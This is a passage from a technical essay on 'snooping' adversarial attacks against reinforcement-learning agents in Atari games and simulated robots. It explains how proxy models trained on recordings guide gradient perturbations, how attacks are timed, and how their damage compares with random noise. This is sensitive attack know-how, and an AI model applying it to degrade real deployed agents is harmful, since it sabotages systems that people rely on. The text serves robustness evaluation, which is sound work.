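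Similar maps are weaker evidence than they seem that the imitator works like the victim. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the output layer of trained DQN agents with random weights and redrew the maps for 1,000 states in each of four games. If a map shows how an agent decides, it should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. Maps made by the blurring method changed much less than those from a similar method that covers patches with a solid colour. Huber and colleagues traced the difference to the blurring method's scoring formula, which adds up changes across all actions. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the learned weights. Similar maps may therefore show that two networks notice the same objects, but reveal little about whether the same change to the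 input would alter both decisions.

Intuition about what a map ought to show is unreliable too. Greydanus and colleagues found that their strong Pong agent, as the ball approached, depended on almost nothing except its own paddle, not even the ball. They explain this by the predictability of the game. (Their agent also had a memory, which the snooping victims lacked.)

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed the use of saliency maps in reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, only three of them backed by further experiments. They then tested a popular claim, that Breakout agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall, by moving the gap, and the highlighting did not follow it. They recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses. The snooping paper's explanation of the assessor's weakness is one such hypothesis, since it is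 based on a map from one game.

An evaluator who owns the victim has both sets of weights, and so can compute the second gradient in the matching formula. Comparing the cosine between the proxy's and the victim's gradients on a few thousand recorded frames with the 0.006 expected of a random direction would show whether the proxy's gradient has the right signs on the right pixels. Repeating the test on assessors trained with increasing amounts of data would help show whether they are limited by noisy labels or by the difference between values and choices.

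## Making the perturbation and choosing when to apply it

After training a proxy, a snooper still has to use it to alter a frame before the victim acts. Inkawhich and colleagues mainly used the fast gradient method (FGM), which needs only one gradient calculation per frame. FGM also works on any differentiable model, including the assessor and the psychic, which are not classifiers.

### One step along the gradient

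FGM treats the proxy's loss J as a linear function of the input near the current observation x. If the loss really were linear, its steepest direction would be the same everywhere, and a single step of the full permitted size would be the best possible attack. The shape of that step depends on the norm:

L∞: x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

L2: x* = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

Here x* is the altered observation and y is the correct answer to the proxy's task. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. The L∞ attack therefore moves every pixel by ε, however much the pixel affects the proxy, while the L2 attack moves each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient. Neither formula depends on the overall size of the gradient.

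Huang and colleagues also tested an L1 version, which limits the total change across all pixels and concentrates it on the few with the largest gradient entries. In Pong, this attack added a fake ball below the real one. With their scaling, a per-pixel budget of 0.001 on 28,224 inputs becomes an L1 budget of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. The snooping experiments used only the L∞ and L2 norms.

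### Supplying the missing label

FGM requires the correct answer y, which the attacker doesn't have in time. The attacker must alter the frame before the victim chooses its action, and so before the next frame or the episode's return is known. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore assume that the proxy has learned its task reasonably well and use the proxy's output as y.

For an imitator, the label is the action it rates most probable. If the imitator gives "up" a probability of 0.8, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and its gradient points towards frames in which "up" is less probable. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of label when attacking agents directly, but for DQN they had to convert the action values to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total. Without the softmax, a tiny change to the frame usually leaves a DQN's choice, and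 hence the loss, unchanged, so the gradient is zero for almost every input. An attacker who uses a DQN surrogate agent needs the same conversion.

This loss pushes the imitator away from its most preferred action without specifying a replacement. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, point out that Pong's six actions have only three different effects, so a perturbation can switch the victim from one "up" action to another and do no harm. Lin and colleagues instead used a slower optimisation method to search for a perturbation that would make the agent take its least preferred action.

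For a regression model such as the assessor, using its own output as the label makes the error e zero. Near zero, the Huber loss is ½e² and its gradient is e times the gradient of the output, so the gradient is also zero. The L∞ formula then changes nothing, and the L2 formula divides zero by zero. Inkawhich and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant k to the label. The error becomes −k and the gradient becomes −k∇V, where V is the predicted value. Because FGM ignores the gradient's overall size, only the sign of a small k affects the perturbation. A positive k produces the change that most lowers the predicted value, and a negative k produces the opposite change.

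This fix could be one reason the psychic's attacks are weaker, besides the scenery it has to predict. If the attacker adds the same constant to every pixel of the predicted frame, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the gradient of the frame's total brightness, so the attack is steered toward the change that most darkens the prediction. A change that moved the predicted paddle without dimming it would leave the total the same, so the gradient would not reflect it. A tester could check this by adding a different random constant to each pixel.

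Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, met a similar problem in a full-access attack that makes the victim's action on the altered state as different as possible from its action on the true one. They added random noise to each step of the search because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the true state. Noise would also give an assessor's loss a gradient, but it would then determine whether the attack pushed towards higher or lower value, whereas a fixed positive constant always lowers the value.

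### When a worse-looking state leads to the same action

An attack can lower the predicted value without changing the victim's action. As an invented example, suppose an observation has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the assessor has learned that V = 3x₁ + x₂. The victim ignores x₁ and takes one action if x₂ is above zero and another if it is not. The gradient of V is (3, 1), so the attack lowers both features.

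With an L∞ budget of 0.03, each feature falls by 0.03. An L2 step of the same length, 0.03 × √2 = 0.042, lowers x₁ by 0.040 and x₂ by only 0.013, because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ in the assessor.

| x₂ before | Attack | x₂ after | Fall in V | Victim's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | L∞, 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.120 | changes |
| 0.02 | L2, 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.134 | stays the same |
| −0.02 | L∞, 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.120 | stays the same |
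| −0.02 | L2, 0.042 | −0.033 | 0.134 | stays the same |

The L2 attack lowers the value more than the L∞ attack but does not change the action. Starting from x₂ = 0.02, the L2 attack would need a budget of more than 0.063 to change the action. An attacker with the victim's own gradient would need just over 0.02, because it would put the whole change into x₂. The L∞ attack succeeds from the same starting point because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so overrating x₁ does not reduce the change to x₂.

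From x₂ = −0.02, both attacks push the observation further from the point where the victim's action would change, and a larger budget pushes it further still. If observations just above and just below zero are equally common, the L∞ attack changes the action half the time, which is no better than moving each feature up or down by 0.03 at random. A negative constant k would work from −0.02 but fail from 0.02, and an attacker at level SR has no obvious way to tell which sign a given frame requires.

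Something similar could happen in Pong. Suppose the ball is approaching slightly above the paddle, so the victim should move up. Making the ball seem even higher would make the state look worse, but the victim would still correctly move up. The harmful change would be to make the ball seem to be below the paddle, but shifting it in that direction may barely lower the value. A perturbation that follows the value gradient may therefore make the state look worse without changing the victim's decision.

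Zhang and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. A low value for an altered state means that the victim would do badly if it were really in that state. But the victim is still in the true state, where the action it picks may be good. They tested this attack with full access on PPO agents controlling simulated robots, using the value function each agent had learned in training. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes under L∞ budgets of 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two tasks.

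| Task | No attack | Random noise | Lowering the value of the altered state | Lowering the value of the resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,036 |

Lowering the state's value cut the reward by over 40% on Hopper, but did no more damage than random noise on Walker2d and little more on Humanoid. The attack in the last column cut rewards by about three quarters or more on every task, so these agents were not simply hard to fool. This is some of the best evidence on why assessors make weak proxies, because the attack was weak on two tasks even though the value functions came from the victims' own training rather than from snooped rewards. Better labels might therefore not be enough to make an assessor dangerous, although the Hopper result shows that a value gradient is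 sometimes useful.

The stronger attack keeps the true state fixed and searches for an altered observation that makes the victim choose an action with a low value in that true state. It needs the victim's network to predict how the victim will react, and an action-value function, which Zhang and colleagues learned from recorded states, actions and rewards. A snooper at level SRA could learn the action-value function from recordings and use an imitator in place of the victim's network. At level SR, neither is available in this form.

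Even an action-value model can have misleading gradients. During training, Zhang and colleagues penalized the model when a small change in action caused a sharp change in value. With this penalty, the attack left the Hopper agent with a reward of 779, compared with 2,757 without it. On Humanoid, however, the attack did more damage without the penalty.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), gives an extreme example of the separation between value and action. An agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones, and earns the same reward for either correct decision. If it always decides correctly, the value of a state depends only on how many parts are left. A model can therefore predict value perfectly while ignoring whether the current part is defective, which is the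 one fact that determines the action. In the two-feature example, such a model would have a weight of zero on x₂.

The same team measured this in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. When the policy and the value function had separate networks, the value network's features carried 48% less information about which action the agent had taken than a shared network's features, and the policy network's features carried 23% more. An assessor is also a separate network trained only to predict value, so its features may well carry less of this information too.

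### Several small steps with momentum

To rely less on FGM's linear approximation, an iterative attack takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Inkawhich and colleagues tested a version with momentum, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It starts with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0, then repeats two calculations:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

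xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

In these formulas, t counts steps of the attack on a single frame, not steps of the game. The vector g accumulates the gradients from successive steps, each divided by the sum of its absolute entries so that no single step dominates. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. At 0, the attack uses only the latest gradient, and at 1 it sums them all. With T steps of size α = ε/T, the total change cannot exceed the budget ε. For an L2 budget, gₜ₊₁/‖gₜ₊₁‖₂ replaces the sign of gₜ₊₁.

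Momentum greatly improved transfer between image classifiers. Dong and colleagues changed pixel values in 1,000 images by up to 16 on a 255-point scale, using ten iterations and μ = 1. The table shows how often perturbations made for Inception v3 fooled that network and two others.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps, no momentum | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
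| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

Plain iteration fooled the original network every time, but its perturbations fooled other networks less often than single-step ones did. Dong and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which the repeated steps find weaknesses specific to one network. Accumulating past gradients steadies the direction of the steps and helps the search avoid those weaknesses.

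In the snooping experiments, the momentum attack did no better than plain FGM, which Inkawhich and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that its extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy, whose loss differs from the victim's. The momentum attack was also unimpressive with surrogate agents, which have the same kind of loss as the victim. They suggest the reason may be that reinforcement learning data varies, which can give two agents trained on the same game quite different decision surfaces.

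The explanation is plausible, but the snooping paper does not test it directly, and momentum is supposed to reduce this kind of overfitting. Another possible cause is the size of the perturbation. FGM always uses the full budget, whereas a series of small steps can partly cancel out. With ten steps of 0.003, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends up only 0.012 from its starting value, although the budget allows 0.03. Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier steps may transfer better partly because they produce a larger total change. The snooping paper gives neither the number of steps nor the decay factor, so a tester who repeats the comparison should report both, along with the final L2 length of each perturbation.

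Momentum also cannot correct a proxy trained on the wrong task. In the two-feature example, the gradient of V is the same everywhere, so ten steps of 0.003 lead to the same point as one step of 0.03.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Altering every frame gives an operator many chances to notice the attack, and many of the changes have little effect. In Pong, for example, a wrong move does little harm when the ball is moving away from the victim's paddle. Lin and colleagues therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. For a DQN, they converted the action values to probabilities with a softmax, subtracted the smallest probability from the largest, and attacked when the difference reached a threshold β. With full access to the agents, they did as much damage on average across five Atari games by attacking 25% of the steps as by attacking all of them.

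A snooper has no action values, and an imitator's probabilities are a poor substitute because they reflect how predictable the victim's action is rather than how much depends on it. If the victim always moves up in some harmless situation, the imitator will learn to predict "up" with near certainty, and the difference between its largest and smallest probabilities will be large although nothing is at stake. Inkawhich and colleagues say that imitators and assessors observe only one policy and so cannot learn from delayed rewards which choices matter.

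Their alternative at level SRA uses the assessor together with a second model, an action-conditioned psychic, which predicts the next state from the current state and a given action. At each time step, the attack does the following:

1. For every possible action, the action-conditioned psychic predicts the state that would follow.
2. The assessor estimates the value of each predicted state.
3. A softmax turns these values into numbers that add up to 1, and the attacker subtracts the smallest from the largest to get the spread.
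4. If the spread is at least β, the attacker perturbs the real frame using a proxy's gradient. Otherwise the frame reaches the victim unchanged.

Suppose the victim has three possible moves, and the assessor assigns the predicted states values of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The softmax gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the spread is 0.50. When the choice of move matters less, the values might be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. The softmax then gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, a spread of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker would alter the first frame but not the second.

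The attacker uses the assessor to compare moves, but the comparison depends on small differences. If the assessor overrates every predicted state by the same amount, the softmax does not change. But if it overrates the first state in the quiet example by 0.5 and underrates the last by 0.5, the values become 1.0, 0.45 and −0.1. The spread rises to 0.35, and the attacker wastes a perturbation. Errors like this are likely because one paddle movement usually changes the true value very little, and because recordings of a skilled victim contain few examples of what follows a bad move.

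The right threshold depends on the scale of the values. Doubling 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 raises the spread from 0.50 to 0.78 without changing the ranking of the moves. A threshold chosen for one game may therefore trigger attacks far too often in another. The attacker can run the first three steps on recorded frames and choose the β that would select, say, a quarter of them, without querying the victim.

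Inkawhich and colleagues tested the timing method on DQN and PPO agents over 30,000 time steps, using FGM with imitator gradients. It did much more damage than attacking at random moments with the same gradients. The two attacks differed only in timing, so this is good evidence that the method finds moments that matter. The researchers expected timing to help most in paddle games such as Pong, where the critical moments are easy to separate from the rest.

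The method did less damage than an attack timed by a surrogate agent, but the surrogate also supplied the gradients for its own attack. These were stronger than the imitator's, so the gap reflects both better timing and better perturbations. Using the surrogate's timing with the imitator's gradients would separate the two effects. Inkawhich and colleagues believe that noisy assessor predictions are the main limit on their method and that less variable reward estimates would improve it.

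An SR attacker cannot use this algorithm, because training the action-conditioned psychic requires recorded actions. Kos and Song tested a rule that needs only a value estimate. They attacked a Pong agent when its value function on the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to winning a point. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 in total. They used the agent's own network for both the timing and the perturbations, so the result shows that the rule can work, but not how well it would work with an assessor. A high value also doesn't guarantee that the next move matters, since the agent may be about to win the point whatever it does.

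Kos and Song also calculated a new perturbation only every tenth frame and applied it to the frames in between. This was as effective as recalculating it for every frame. Reusing the perturbation doesn't make the attack harder to notice, because every frame is still perturbed, but it gives a slow attacker more time for each calculation.

Each of these rules is based on a single moment, though the damage often takes several wrong moves. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses when to start an attack on a team of agents by predicting how far the team's action values will fall over the initial attack and several follow-up steps. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* generates perturbations that are correlated over time, on the grounds that separate gradient attacks at each step do not account for the long-term goal.

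## Measuring success against random noise and full-access attacks

A victim's score can collapse under attack even if the proxy has learned nothing useful, because almost any disturbance of the image may confuse the network. Two reference points help interpret a low score. Random noise of the same size shows how much damage an attacker could do without eavesdropping, and a full-access attack shows roughly how much the perturbation budget allows. The published tests of snooping attacks that include a noise comparison date mainly from 2019 to 2021, and their results differ on how much more damage eavesdropping does than noise alone.

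### The Atari experiments

Inkawhich and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on the Atari games Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Before testing any proxy, they added uniform random noise to the frames, and even small amounts greatly lowered the agents' scores. They suspect that the agents overfit to clean training frames, which lack the varied lighting, grain and half-hidden objects of natural photographs.

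If random noise alone makes an agent play badly, a successful attack on that agent shows little about the proxy. The team therefore trained agents on frames with random noise added and attacked only those. These agents withstood noise better than ordinary ones and played almost as well on clean frames.

In the main experiment, the attacker altered every frame at one of five budgets, under either the L∞ or the L2 norm. The team averaged the victim's total reward over 10 episodes at each setting. Their upper baseline was a surrogate agent of the same design as the victim, trained in the same game. They also included the score of a player that moves at random. A victim that scores no higher than this player gains nothing from seeing the screen. An even lower score can mean that the victim is consistently choosing bad moves, or that it is just repeating one action.

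The paper shows the results as curves and gives no table of rewards, so only the ranking is clear.

| Proxy | Attacker reads | Result against hardened victims |
|---|---|---|
| imitator | states, actions | comparable to the surrogate agent in all four games |
| assessor | states, rewards | generally needs a larger budget to match the surrogate and the imitator |
| psychic | states | generally weaker than the surrogate and the imitator, but about equal to both on Breakout |

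The most striking result is that the imitator, which only recorded states and actions, did about as much damage as an attacker who could train in the game without limit. The assessor's result is less alarming for an operator who leaks rewards but not actions, but leaked rewards were still enough for a damaging attack. The main difference was that the attacker had to change the frames more.

Because the victims were trained with noise, comparing the attacks with random noise is a good test of whether the proxies learned anything. If noise does little harm but a perturbation of the same size ruins the score, the perturbation must be pushing the input in a direction to which the network is sensitive. However, the paper's text doesn't give the range of the training noise, and plain noise might become harmful again beyond that range. This matters most for the assessor, which needs larger perturbations.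 Uniform noise is also a poor match for an L2 perturbation that concentrates on a few pixels. A better control would move the same perturbation to a random place on the screen.

### Noise as a rival attack

In the same year, Zhao and colleagues compared imitator-based attacks with Gaussian noise and found little difference in the damage. Their victims were agents trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN). They do not describe hardening these agents against noise. They computed perturbations with FGM and with projected gradient descent, which takes several gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within the budget. They averaged each result over 20 runs.

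On CartPole, the crafted perturbations changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same L2 norm, whichever algorithm had trained the victim. But they lowered the score only slightly more than noise on CartPole and the two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. The team called the lack of a noise baseline in earlier work a serious methodological deficiency.

The perturbation size needed to do serious damage differed greatly between games. An L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make a Pong agent fail, while Space Invaders needed at least 4.0. Spread evenly over the 7,056 pixels of the newest frame, these perturbations change each pixel by about 2.4 and 12 steps on a 255-step grey scale. Results also varied widely from run to run, which the team attributes to the state of the game when the attack begins, since an agent far from any hazard is harder to defeat.

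The attack's late start may have narrowed the gap between it and random noise. The imitator needed a history of the victim's play before it could make a prediction, and the victim collected reward in the meantime. On CartPole, the history was 50 steps long and the agent earns a point for every step it survives, so no attack could push the score below about 50.

### How both findings can hold

The two experiments differ most clearly in their victims. Ordinary Atari agents seem to have two separate weaknesses. They cope badly with any frame unlike their training data, and they are especially sensitive to changes in certain directions. Noise exploits the first weakness, while a crafted perturbation exploits both. If the first is enough to ruin the score, exploiting the second can't lower it much further. Training on noise reduces the first weakness but leaves much of the second, so a crafted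 perturbation then lowers the score noticeably more than noise does.

On this account, Inkawhich and colleagues show that proxies learn something about the victim that transfers, while Zhao and colleagues show that an attacker may not need it. Someone who can already rewrite every frame that reaches an ordinary agent could use random noise instead of spending days recording the agent.

The number of flipped actions is also a poor guide to the number of points lost. Many wrong moves in Pong are harmless, and even when the moves matter, it can take more than one wrong move to lose a point. As an invented example, suppose the victim makes ten moves as the ball approaches and misses it if at least two are wrong. Suppose also that each move is twice as likely to be wrong under a crafted perturbation as under noise, independently of the other moves.

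| Perturbation budget | Wrong moves under noise | Balls missed under noise | Wrong moves under attack | Balls missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 5% | 9% | 10% | 26% |
| large | 30% | 85% | 60% | over 99% |

At the small budget, the attack makes the victim miss three times as many balls as noise does. At the large budget, the attack still flips twice as many actions as noise, but the two scores would look similar because noise alone already makes the victim lose most of the points. Comparing attacks with noise at such large budgets therefore can't show that an attack is better.

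The two teams also used different noise. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε changes most pixels by less than the full budget. On a four-frame Atari state at ε = 0.03, this noise has an L2 length of about 2.9, against up to 5.04 for an L∞ attack with FGM. Comparing the two at equal ε therefore favours the attack. Zhao and colleagues matched Gaussian noise to their attacks by L2 length, which removes that advantage and lets some pixels change by roughly four times the typical amount. Noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε would match an L∞ FGM attack in both the L2 and L∞ norms.

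Random noise is a stronger baseline when the observation contains few numbers. The typical cosine between a random direction and the victim's gradient is 0.006 for a stack of four Atari frames but 0.5 for CartPole's four measurements, so random changes to CartPole's measurements often point in a harmful direction by chance. Zhao and colleagues plot how often each perturbation flipped the victim's action only for CartPole. It is therefore unclear whether their crafted perturbations flipped more actions than noise did on Pong or Space Invaders, and a weak proxy could explain the scores on those games just as well as flips that did no harm.

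Their imitator may have been weaker for this purpose because it relied partly on past actions and frames, which the attack left unchanged. The imitator in the snooping paper saw only the four stacked frames, all of which the attack altered.

Zhao and colleagues found a use for crafted perturbations that doesn't depend on the score. In their "time-bomb" attack, the attacker alters a single frame to change an action several steps later. They used an L∞ budget of 0.3, ten times the 0.03 in the snooping paper's Pong example. They found that sending the agent down a different path often did little harm to its score, which supports the idea that many changed actions don't lower the score. But if success only means that the later action differs from the original one, any disturbance that diverts the game will sometimes succeed by chance, so this result also needs a noise baseline.

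One experiment could separate these explanations by training ordinary and noise-hardened agents on the same games and attacking both with each team's imitator, using noise of matching size as a control. If hardening explains the disagreement, Zhao and colleagues' imitator should clearly beat noise on hardened Pong agents, and Inkawhich and colleagues' imitator should lose most of its lead over noise on ordinary agents. If the imitator's design explains it, one imitator should beat noise on both kinds of agent and the other on neither.

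Two further controls would help. One is a perturbation from a proxy with random, untrained weights. Its gradient has some of the spatial structure that an image network produces and white noise lacks, but it contains no information from the recordings. The other is a perturbation that the trained proxy computed for a different frame. If either does as much damage as the real attack, what the proxy learned about the current situation adds little to the attack.

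### Imitators against simulated robots

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) published figures from a separate test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They attacked PPO agents that control simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents observe lists of numbers rather than images, with 11 numbers for the one-legged Hopper, 17 each for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for the four-legged Ant.

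For the snooping attack, the team recorded each agent's states and actions over 100 episodes and trained an imitator on them. At every step, they searched for the altered observation that most changed the imitator's action and passed it to the victim. For the full-access attack, they ran the same search on the victim's own network, which allows a direct comparison with snooping. The random-noise attack added uniform noise within the same L∞ budget.

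The strongest attack used an adversary, a second agent trained by reinforcement learning to perturb the victim's observations. The adversary earns a reward whenever the victim loses one. Training it doesn't require the victim's weights, but it does require running the victim repeatedly on altered observations, which a snooper cannot do. The team trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each victim and reported the most damaging one.

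The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over 50 episodes for agents with no defence.

| Task | Budget (L∞) | No attack | Random noise | Imitator attack | Same attack on the victim's network | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 ± 98 | 5,486 ± 1,378 | 1,637 ± 843 | 1,836 ± 866 | −660 ± 218 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 ± 758 | 5,261 ± 1,005 | 3,668 ± 547 | 1,759 ± 828 | −872 ± 436 |
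| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 ± 635 | 3,007 ± 1,200 | 2,786 ± 962 | 2,869 ± 1,271 | 1,086 ± 516 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 ± 542 | 2,101 ± 793 | 2,234 ± 1,103 | 1,410 ± 655 | 636 ± 9 |

Rewards on different tasks have different scales, and some are negative because the strongest attack makes the robot run backwards. Dividing the reward lost to each attack by the reward lost to the strongest one puts them on a common scale:

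damage share = (reward with no attack − reward under this attack) / (reward with no attack − reward under the strongest attack)

For the imitator on HalfCheetah, this ratio is (7,117 − 1,637) / (7,117 + 660) = 5,480 / 7,777, or about 70%. The next table also includes a full-access attack that follows the gradient of a value function.

| Task | Random noise | Imitator attack | Same attack on the victim's network | Value-gradient attack |
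|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21% | 70% | 68% | 17% |
| Ant | 6% | 31% | 60% | 11% |
| Walker2d | 43% | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| Hopper | 42% | 37% | 69% | 67% |

Eavesdropping clearly helped the attacker on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker2d and Hopper it did about as well as random noise, but apparently for different reasons. On Walker2d, the same search barely beat noise even when run on the victim's own network, so a perfect copy of the victim would probably not have helped. Changing the action as much as possible isn't a good way to make that robot fall over. On Hopper, the search worked well on the victim's network and poorly on the imitator, which suggests the problem was the imitator.

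Observation length may explain part of the pattern. Noise did worst on Ant, which has by far the most inputs, and relatively well on Hopper, which has the fewest. But Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 inputs, and noise had twice the share on Walker2d despite a budget only a third as large. How easily the robot loses its balance probably also matters.

These attackers saw the victim's actions, so the results don't directly measure how well attacks work at level SR. The imitator also had the same network structure as the victim, two hidden layers of 64 units, which was an advantage the Atari imitators lacked. But the attackers had a modest amount of data, 100 recorded episodes of at most 1,000 steps each.

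### How far to trust the shares

Because the standard deviations are large, some of the gaps may be due to chance. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Combining the standard errors of the noise and imitator results shows how well the two can be told apart with 50 episodes.

| Task | Extra reward lost to the imitator attack, compared with noise | Standard error of the difference |
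|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,849 | 228 |
| Ant | 1,593 | 162 |
| Walker2d | 221 | 218 |
| Hopper | −133 | 192 |

The differences on HalfCheetah and Ant are far too large to be chance variation between episodes. The differences on Walker2d and Hopper are about the size of their standard errors or smaller, so the data don't show that the imitator beat noise on Walker2d or that noise beat the imitator on Hopper. With only 10 episodes, as in the Atari study, the standard errors would be more than twice as large.

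The Hopper figure is also questionable because the same imitator result, 2,234 ± 1,103, appears in the table for two agents, one with an ordinary network and one with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. Two agents are very unlikely to match in both the average and the standard deviation, so one entry is possibly a copying error. Two other agents in the table have identical entries for no attack and for the value-gradient attack, which adds to the suspicion. If the repeated figure belongs to the LSTM agent, the imitator's true result on the ordinary Hopper agent is unknown.

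The LSTM agents are a second set of undefended victims. On Ant, the imitator's share was 32%, against 4% for noise. On HalfCheetah it was 23% against 3%, and on Walker2d 33% against 14%. The Walker2d difference, a reward of 292, is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The imitator therefore beat noise on HalfCheetah and Ant for both kinds of network, but its share on HalfCheetah fell from 70% to 23%, so a single percentage for the damage an eavesdropper can do would be misleading even for one robot.

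On the LSTM HalfCheetah agent, the imitator attack, which is computed on a copy of the victim, reduced the reward to 4,088, while the same attack computed on the victim's own network reduced it to 4,768. The difference of 680 is over six times its standard error. Full access to the network evidently doesn't guarantee the most damaging attack, because the search maximises the change in action, which is only loosely related to the loss of reward.

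Standard errors also leave out the variation between agents. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness, which guards against a lucky or unlucky choice, but each row still describes only one victim. In the 2021 table, noise reduced the Hopper agent's reward by about four times as much as in the same group's 2020 tests with the same budget, and the Walker2d agent's by about ten times as much. Because the effect of noise varies this much between agents that play about equally well, an imitator's margin over noise on one agent may not hold for another.

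The imitator's shares also depend on which attack they are measured against. Before the learned adversary, the strongest attack in the table used a specially trained action-value function, with the best of 30 versions reported for each agent. It left the HalfCheetah agent with a reward of 489 and the Ant agent with 268. Measured against that attack, the imitator's shares would be 83% and 37% instead of 70% and 31%. The snooper's attack is the same in both comparisons, and the shares are lower against the learned adversary because that adversary is stronger.

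### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests on images, an attack's measured success depended heavily on the choice of upper baseline. Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on Rainbow agents in three Atari games, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. In Pong, the victim won by 21 points with no attack. A full-access attack that tries to change the victim's action as much as possible lowered this margin to 15, while another that combines the victim's gradients with a trained adversary lowered it to −21. SEBA lowered it to 3, which is three times the damage of the first full-access attack but only 43% of the damage of the second.

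The type of learned adversary that was strongest on the simulated robots did poorly on Atari images, lowering the score only from 21 to 18 in Pong and from 34 to 32 in Freeway, a road-crossing game. Finding a perturbation by trial and error is much harder with thousands of pixels than with a robot observation of 17 numbers. An attack's damage as a share of this adversary's damage therefore can't be compared between the robot tasks and Atari, where the adversary does so little damage that almost any competent attack would look strong.

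Attacks computed on a surrogate agent, the upper baseline in the snooping paper, can also be much weaker than attacks with full access to the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the same attacks on Breakout, computing them either on the victim's network or on a surrogate that the attacker trained in the game. The table gives the victim's average score over 10 runs.

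| Attack | DQN victim, own network | DQN victim, substitute | PPO victim, own network | PPO victim, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| fast gradient attack | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| the paper's own attack | 7 | 28 | 7 | 20 |

With the substitute instead of the victim's network, the fast gradient attack did about three quarters as much damage, and the paper's own attack did about 95% as much. Part of the shortfall may come from differences in how the substitute and the victim were trained. Even so, attacks described as comparable to the surrogate in the Atari study are probably somewhat weaker than full-access attacks, at least for one-step attacks like the ones that study used.

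Neither the SEBA tables nor the main tables of the 2026 paper include random noise. The omission is odd in the 2026 paper, which used random noise to generate a fifth of the training data for its own attack. It also makes the weaker results hard to interpret. A fall from 34 to 32 in Freeway might mean that the adversary learned a little, or any disturbance of that size might have the same effect.

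### The missing test of a reward-only proxy

The 2019 Atari experiments still seem to be the only direct evidence on an attacker at level SR, whose proxy is trained only on states and rewards. Inkawhich and colleagues published them again in 2020 with the same conclusions.

Later work that looks similar gives the attacker more access. SEBA learns from rewards, but its attacker also reads actions and runs the victim on altered frames. Fan and colleagues prepare their attack from recordings that include actions. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attack that imitates a DQN trains on the victim's value for every action, which a recording of ordinary play would not contain.

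The value-gradient attack in the MuJoCo table is the nearest substitute for a test, since an assessor also supplies the gradient of a value estimate. The attack did better than noise on Hopper (67% to 42%) and slightly better on Ant (11% to 6%), but worse on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A snooper would have to learn its value function from the rewards it observes, so these figures, if anything, overstate how well its attack would work. They suggest that on such robots an SR attacker would often gain little from its recordings and could not tell beforehand which tasks they would help with.

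This is hard to reconcile with the damage done by assessor-based attacks in the Atari games, unless the hardened victims explain the difference. Comparing these attacks with random noise on both ordinary and hardened Atari agents would take little compute by current standards, and it would fill the largest gap in the evidence on snooping.

### What a sound test must report

A test report should give the victim's reward and its standard deviation with no attack, under random noise and under each attack. Percentages are useful for comparison, but readers need the rewards to recompute them against a better baseline. When the report gives one attack's effect as a percentage of another's, it should also name the attack used as the baseline and state what access it needed.

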